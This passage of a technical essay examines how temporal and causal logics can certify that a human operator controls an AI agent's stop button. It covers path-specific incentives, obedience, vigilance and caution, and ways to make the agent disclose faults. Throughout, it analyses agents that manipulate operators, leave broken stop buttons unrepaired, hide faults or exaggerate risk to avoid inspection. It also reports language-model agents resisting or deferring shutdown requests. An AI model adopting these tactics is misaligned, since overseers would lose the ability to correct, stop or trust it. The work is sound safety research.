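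Even an ordinary agent has no incentive to influence the operator who ignores its reports. The moves, final states and rewards are the same for her as for the operator who reacts to reports, so both have the same game structure from the first example, where the only proposition is "stopped". No formula about that structure can be true for one operator and false for the other, in ATL or in any more expressive logic. Distinguishing them requires information about how the operator responds, either in the formula or in the propositions that hold in each state.

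Strategy Logic has variables for strategies, so one can write a formula that compares the same human plan under different AI strategies. For example, the formula can say that the operator has some plan that leads to a stop under one AI strategy but not under another. This is true of almost anyone who can read the reports, since one possible plan is to press the button only after a plain report. It is not true of every plan, because she could also decide to always press it. The designer wants to know about the plan she actually has, which neither "some plan" nor "every plan" identifies.

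*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) describes another limit of Strategy Logic. The logic can combine yes-or-no statements about separate runs, but it cannot compare the runs step by step. Suppose slanted reports never prevent the operator from pressing the button but make her press it later. Every run then contains a stop, and the influence can be seen only by comparing one run with another.

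**HyperATL\*** was designed for such comparisons. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, extend ATL with names for runs, so that a formula can relate what happens on one run to what happens on another. One use is in computer security, where secret inputs should not affect what an outsider can observe. If the agent's report takes the place of the secret input and the operator's decision takes the place of the output, their security formula becomes

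∀π. ⟨⟨human⟩⟩π′. G(pressed_π ↔ pressed_π′).

Here π and π′ are runs, and G means "always from now on". The formula means that for every run, the operator has a strategy that produces the same decisions on another run, whatever the AI does there. This is true in the stop-button example because she can always decide to press or always decide not to. The formula expresses her ability to decide independently of the reports, and it stays true even if every slanted report persuades her.

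A stricter formula would require the operator's decisions to be the same on every pair of runs. That formula is false whenever she has at least two moves to choose from.

HyperATL* captures a limit on ability that formulas about runs alone can miss. In an example from Beutner and Finkbeiner, a scheduler chooses between two subprograms before the next secret input arrives. One leaks information when the input is odd, and the other when it is even. For any sequence of inputs, there is a run without leaks. This satisfies a formula that requires only that such a run exist, but no scheduler could find the run without knowing the inputs in advance. A strategy in HyperATL* can't depend on the other players' future moves on the run it controls. An operator is in the scheduler's position if she has to decide, before she receives the report, whether to order an audit.

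Applying the method to the operator would also require her to respond the same way on both runs. The 2023 extension can require several players, such as a team of robots, to share a strategy, but it does not make one player keep her strategy from one run to the next. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) allows this by combining named runs with strategy variables. A formula can let the operator follow strategy x on two runs, let the AI follow different strategies on them, and require her decision to be the same on both. If x is how she actually responds, the formula states that the AI does not influence her decision. As in Strategy Logic, the formula can range over possible values of x, but it does not identify which one matches her actual response.

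A program can always determine whether a HyperATL* formula holds in a finite game structure, though the work can grow doubly exponentially with each quantifier over strategies. But no program can do this for every formula of Hyper Strategy Logic, so Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a restricted part of that logic for which it is possible.

In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) show that comparing runs is equivalent to reasoning about players with limited information, for formulas without a certain kind of nesting. They run several copies of the game side by side and prevent the players in each copy from seeing the other copies. In the stop-button example, one copy could contain the slanted report and another the plain one, with the operator in each unaware of the other copy. The simulator that trains a path-specific agent also runs the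 same situation twice, but it already contains the operator's response function.

### Using the predictions in the causal game

Kerkhove and colleagues' game structure also contains that function, although they do not use it for this purpose. After the AI's move, the state already records the decision that the causal model predicts for the operator. Even plain ATL can therefore express influence on her decision, for one setting of the noise:

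⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X(H = stop) ∧ ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X(H = continue).

X means "in the next state". The formula is true if the AI has one move after which the model predicts that the operator will stop it, and another after which the model predicts that the operator will let it continue. This holds when N is 2, 3, 4 or 5, which is four days in ten. For the operator who ignores the reports, the formula is always false.

To express the path-specific substitution as well, a designer can compare three runs:

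- On the actual run, the agent slants its report and the operator makes her predicted decision.
- On the default run, the agent reports plainly and she makes her predicted decision.
- On the mixed run, the agent slants its report and she makes the decision from the default run.

The formula requires the reward on the mixed run to equal the reward on the actual run. When N is 3, these rewards are −1 and 9, so the formula is false. If the button is disconnected, both rewards are 9 and the formula is true. When each player makes only one choice, there are few enough cases to list in ATL, but a logic with named runs can state the requirement once for a long series of decisions. The requirement applies to all runs that fit the description and needs no quantifier over strategies. The prototype checker that Beutner and Finkbeiner built for HyperATL* can check formulas of this simple kind, at least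 for small systems.

The agent has no incentive to influence the decision if the requirement holds for every setting of the noise and every alternative action. There may be no incentive even if the requirement fails for some settings, because the definition compares averages, and gains in some settings can cancel losses in others. None of these formulas calculates an average or finds the agent's best policy. A designer who wants the full causal property has to add probabilities and optimisation to the logic, but it is simpler to calculate the incentive directly from the causal model.

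### Logics of information and influence

An ability formula can also miss differences in how much someone learns. Tabatabaei and Jamroga compare two voting systems in which a voter votes on two proposals while someone tries to coerce her. In both, she can vote as she likes without the coercer learning how she voted on either proposal. But in one system he can narrow the four possible combinations of votes down to two, while in the other he cannot rule out any. A natural formula about her ability to keep each vote secret is true in both systems. Tabatabaei and Jamroga add an operator that measures uncertainty as the logarithm of the number of remaining possibilities, which gives 1 bit in the less secure system and 2 bits in the other.

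A designer could use the same measure to require that the operator have no uncertainty about a list of known risks when she decides. An agent that omitted the risk section would violate the requirement, even if it had no incentive to mislead her. But the measure depends only on what she can distinguish, so it does not capture flattery or time pressure.

Lorini and Sartor's logic of social influence addresses the subject most directly. It describes how one agent's choice affects which choices are rational for another, so it would suit cases where an agent makes stopping a worse option for the operator. It fits less well when the operator is tired or reassured by a report's tone, because her decision may change even though the rational choice has not. Predicting that change again takes a model of how she responds.

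### Limits of the translation

Each causal game represents one setting of the noise, so the running example needs a separate game for each of the ten values of N. Analysing these games separately can make the agent look better informed than it is. An agent that knew N could report plainly when N is 1, slant its report when N is 2 or 3, and work carefully on other days. It would earn 9.85 on average, but an agent that doesn't know N can earn at most 8. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest that a game structure in which agents have limited knowledge might combine the separate settings. For the stop button, such a structure would have to prevent the AI from choosing different moves in games it cannot tell apart.

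The construction is also deterministic once the noise and the moves are fixed. A natural alternative is a stochastic game, in which each combination of moves leads to a probability distribution over next states. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use such games to study responsibility by considering what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A stochastic game could represent how often the operator stops the agent after each report, but not how she would have reacted to a different report on the same day. Path-specific scores can depend on how her reactions to different reports on the same day are related, as they do in the example of a program written in two languages, so a translation into stochastic games would have to preserve the noise in some form.

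Finally, the causal model cannot contain loops. A loop arises when an operator learns from the agent's reports while the agent learns from her decisions, unless the model has separate variables for each week. Kerkhove and colleagues expect that adding time to the model could help but leave this for future work. Separate weekly variables make the game grow quickly, because every new sequence of moves leads to a new state. With three moves for the AI and two for the operator each week, ten weeks produce about 60 million final states.

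## Adding obedience, vigilance and a working stop button

An agent that gains nothing by changing the operator's decision also has no reason to help her make a good one, for example by telling her what is wrong with its work. It may also score higher on its objective if her decision never takes effect. Anyone who certifies that the operator controls the agent therefore has to require more than an objective that places no value on influencing her decisions.

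### What a corrigible agent does

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets four criteria. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A path-specific objective on the operator's decision mainly helps prevent manipulation.

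Utility indifference, Armstrong's method of compensating a stopped agent for what it loses, does not ensure that the agent makes the repairs or that new agents obey. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent on a construction project that writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the stop button, but they prove that it would not give up anything, however small, to do so, because it plans as if nobody will press the button.

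Suppose the stop button in the running example has come loose, and the agent can fix it but loses 0.2 from its score for doing so. Until someone fixes the button, the agent continues regardless of what the operator decides. The table gives the scores for careful work.

| Objective | Leave the button broken | Repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Path-specific, plain report as default | 11.5 | 5.3 |
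| Path-specific, with a penalty of 15 for running after a stop decision | 4 | 5.3 |

Under utility indifference, the agent leaves the button broken because repairing it would lose 0.2. Under the plain path-specific objective, it gains 6.2 by leaving the button broken, for the same reason that the path-specific agent cut the wire to the button. The objective in the last row subtracts 15 whenever the assumed decision is "stop" and the agent keeps running. Any penalty above 12.4 makes the agent repair the button. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by persuading the operator not to stop it, because the penalty also uses the assumed decision.

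It is harder to say how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its stop button working. Soares and colleagues reject the idea that it should do so "at all costs", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

### Defining the conditions

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a causal model that contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

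The agent first acts (D₁), for example by writing a report. The human then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it continue, and the agent decides how to respond (D₂). S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has built have shut down. U is the human's utility, where 0 is a neutral level.

**Obedience** requires that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The intervention matters because an agent that persuades every operator not to stop it never disobeys an actual request, so it would pass a test that covered only the requests people make. Carey and Everitt call that weaker property obedience on distribution. Full obedience also depends on how the agent would respond to requests that nobody actually makes.

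**Vigilance** is a condition on the human. She has to request shutdown whenever

E[U | what she knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what she knows],

where U_{S=0} is her utility if the agent shuts down. She may also request it more often than this.

**Caution** requires that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, meaning that shutting the agent down does no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a company's payroll so that nobody gets paid if it stops.

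A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

Language-model agents do not always obey shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models by inserting such requests into their task runs. Some agents resisted because they doubted the request's authority, and others because they wanted to finish work that seemed nearly complete. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but still deferred it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Agents that resisted a request about a production incident usually questioned whether it was genuine, while those that resisted a scheduled shutdown usually prioritized the task. Testing only one kind of request could therefore miss some of this resistance.

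### What the conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The proof considers what she knows when she decides whether to request shutdown. When her information favours shutdown, vigilance means she requests it and obedience means the agent complies, so she gets the utility of a shutdown. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutdown on average. Her expected utility is therefore at least what shutdown would give her, E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution ensures that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

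An agent could also shut down at the right times without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human's information favours stopping, whatever she requests. Together with caution, shutdown alignment gives the same guarantee by nearly the same proof.

Their chatbot example shows that shutdown alignment doesn't rule out manipulation or disobedience. A conversation is worth 1 to the half of users who enjoy it and −1 to the half who don't. One chatbot manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It ends exactly the conversations users don't enjoy and achieves an average of 0.5, as much as a chatbot that leaves users alone and obeys them. But if the users come to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot scores −1, which is worse than shutting down.

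We can therefore test whether the human is really in control by asking what would happen if she changed her mind. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of changes in her values and behaviour if, after each change, letting the policy run is at least as good for her as shutting it down. ("At least as good" follows Carey's thesis; the conference paper prints a strict inequality, which would rule out an agent that always shuts down.) The main theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves her vigilant.

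In one direction, obedience concerns what happens after an intervention on H, so changing the human's values and habits cannot affect it. She is still vigilant by assumption, and the proof of benefit holds up to its last step, which requires caution. In the other direction, suppose the agent might disobey, or the human might fail to request a shutdown she needs. We can then choose values for her that make that case arbitrarily bad, so that the policy is worse than a shutdown. The conditions require probability 1 because any lapse would be disastrous for a human with certain values.

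### Manipulation that remains possible

Carey and Everitt themselves point out that shutdown instructability does not rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it, because the cure outweighs the harm. The agent might even manipulate her into being vigilant.

They claim that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition of vigilance does not guarantee this, as a constructed example shows. One task in five contains a fault. A finished task is worth 10 to the operator if it is sound and −30 if it is faulty, and a stopped task is worth 0. If the agent's report has a risk section that reveals the fault, she stops the faulty tasks and gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Without that section, all reports look the same, and continuing is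 worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. She lets every task continue and still counts as vigilant, since 2 is more than 0. The agent meets all three conditions even though omitting the section lowers her average outcome by 6.

If a faulty task were worth −50 instead, continuing without the section would be worth −2, so a vigilant operator would have to stop every task. That would be safe, but she would get no use out of the agent. Carey and Everitt note that information can let her stay vigilant while stopping fewer tasks.

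Real operators will also have lapses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that people lose vigilance when they monitor a process that rarely demands action, which is the job of someone waiting to press such a button.

### How the proposed algorithms fare

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference, the path-specific objective with fixed weights on both decisions, produces a shutdown-instructable policy if three conditions hold. The penalty for running after a request to stop must be large enough, some obedient policy must exist, and the highest-scoring policies must be cautious and keep the human vigilant. The last condition assumes much of what a certifier needs to find out.

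Utility indifference needs stronger assumptions and ensures only obedience on distribution. One assumption is that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. This is false if it has already built other agents that won't stop.

Both methods fail in a counterexample where manipulating the operator earns the agent a little extra reward, apart from any effect on her request. Both kinds of agent therefore manipulate her. She then sometimes fails to request a shutdown she needs, and her expected utility is −1/4.

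Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead makes the human's own utility the agent's objective, which the agent must infer from her behavior. It is shutdown aligned if, among other things, the agent can infer exactly what she values. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that scrambles a person's request because it expects to decode the result. If the agent is wrong about how she reacts to the scrambling, her expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves her alone and follows her instruction achieves 2/3 either way.

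Their own algorithm maximises reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It works by definition whenever some policy satisfies all three. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could write that down could have the agent maximise it directly.

### The conflict between informing and not influencing

The operator can be vigilant without stopping everything only if she knows about faults, and the agent often detects them first. Telling her about a fault is useful only if it can change her decision, but a path-specific objective does not reward the agent for that change. Carey and Everitt accept that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

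A designer might try to keep the effect of honest information and cut only the effect of pressure. The operator's beliefs and the pressure on her then get separate nodes:

A → beliefs → H → R

A → pressure → H → R

Cutting the arrow from A to pressure removes the reward for hurrying or flattering her. But a path still runs from the agent's decision through her beliefs and H to a utility, so by the graphical criterion the diagram again admits an instrumental control incentive on her decision.

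In the fault example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for every finished task, sound or not, and loses 0.1 for writing the risk section. With the path through beliefs intact, disclosing the fault yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 = 7.9 and silence yields 10. If the designer cuts that path too, silence yields only 0.1 more than disclosure. Keeping the "honest" path raises the agent's incentive to hide the fault from 0.1 to 2.1, because the same arrow represents the influence of true, false and selective statements. Separating them would require a definition of honest reporting, which the diagram cannot provide.

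The kept path would help if the reward matched the operator's interests. An agent that lost 30 for a faulty task would earn 7.9 by disclosing and 2 by keeping quiet. But the operator has a stop button because nobody is sure that the reward is right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

Some influence on the shutdown decision is welcome. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent not try to cause a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A path-specific agent can warn humans of such a catastrophe, but its objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

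### Informing her without rewarding the effect

**A separate duty to disclose.** The designer can add a term to the score that depends on the report and the facts, but not on the operator's reaction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes close to this. The agent gets separate rewards for waiting for approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, with weights that put the safety rewards ahead of the task. The truthfulness reward is +1 if every statement the agent makes is true and −1 otherwise, so an agent gets +1 if it says nothing, or if its report is true but leaves out the risk section. Nayebi also has to assume that the human is vigilant to prove that she benefits.

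A real duty to disclose would list questions that every report has to answer and penalise missing answers as well as false ones. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. A path-specific objective removes that gain, so a modest penalty is enough, as it was for the missing risk section. The agent could still bury a true answer on page 90, since it has no motive either to hide the answer or to make it easy to find.

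A separate monitor could inspect the agent's work and report to the operator. If the monitor affects the agent's reward only through the operator's decision, a path-specific agent gains nothing by fooling it. But the monitor needs its own objective, and if its reward depends on what she decides, it has an incentive to influence her too. Carey and Everitt mention AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. A debater rewarded for winning her verdict also has an incentive to influence it, and the protection comes from an opponent that can expose its tricks. A monitor also can't report what only the agent knows, such as that it skipped a test without leaving a trace.

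**A reward for accuracy.** The designer could have the agent state the probability that its work contains a fault, have an inspector check later, and subtract the squared error from the agent's score. If 20% of tasks are faulty, an agent that always states 0.2 loses 0.16 per task on average, while one that finds out which tasks are faulty loses nothing. The designer can scale up the penalty until looking for faults is worth the effort.

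The choice of tasks to inspect can bring back the incentive to influence the operator. Suppose inspectors check only finished tasks, and the operator stops any task if the agent reports a fault probability above 0.6. An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 expects to lose 0.25 if it reports 0.5. If it reports 0.7, she stops the task, nobody inspects it, and the agent loses nothing, so it gains by exaggerating the risk. If inspectors chose tasks without regard to her decision, the agent would lose 0.29 on average by reporting 0.7, and honesty would be best. The question the agent answers also has to be about something her decision can't change, such as whether the code contains a fault.

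### What to require, and on what evidence

Even a well-informed operator may not act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs besides a correct understanding of the situation, including authority, relevant skills and a willingness to intervene. It adds that an intervention must be feasible given its effort, cost and risk. An operator who knows about a fault may let the task run because stopping it would mean missing a deadline.

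The designer should check caution first. If an agent runs an electricity network, switching it off directly may be dangerous, so even a stop button that works perfectly would be little help. Each of the other requirements needs its own evidence, because an agent and its operator can meet any four of them while failing the fifth.

| Requirement | Evidence that would support it | A failure the others would miss |
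|---|---|---|
| Ability property: she can secure a stop whatever the agent does | A check of the formula on the game structure, and trials of the button in every state | The agent could cut the wire but has no reason to. An attacker who takes it over might have one. |
| Incentive condition: the agent gains nothing by changing her decision | A causal diagram with the arrows cut, and agents trained with operators who react differently | The agent hides faults so that she won't stop it, but its work is good enough on average that a vigilant operator lets it continue. |
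| Obedience: it shuts down whenever she asks | Stop requests of several kinds at random points in real tasks, with a search for other agents still running | The agent submits its work first and then stops, so "stopped" still becomes true in the end. |
| Vigilance: she asks when her information favours stopping | Planted faults during ordinary shifts, and a check of her authority, skills and time | After months without a problem, she approves honest reports unread. |
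| Stability: influence that the agent does not aim at her is unlikely to harm her judgement | A comparison of her decisions after the agent's own reports and after default reports on the same tasks | The agent drops the risk section to save time, and she lets faulty tasks through. |
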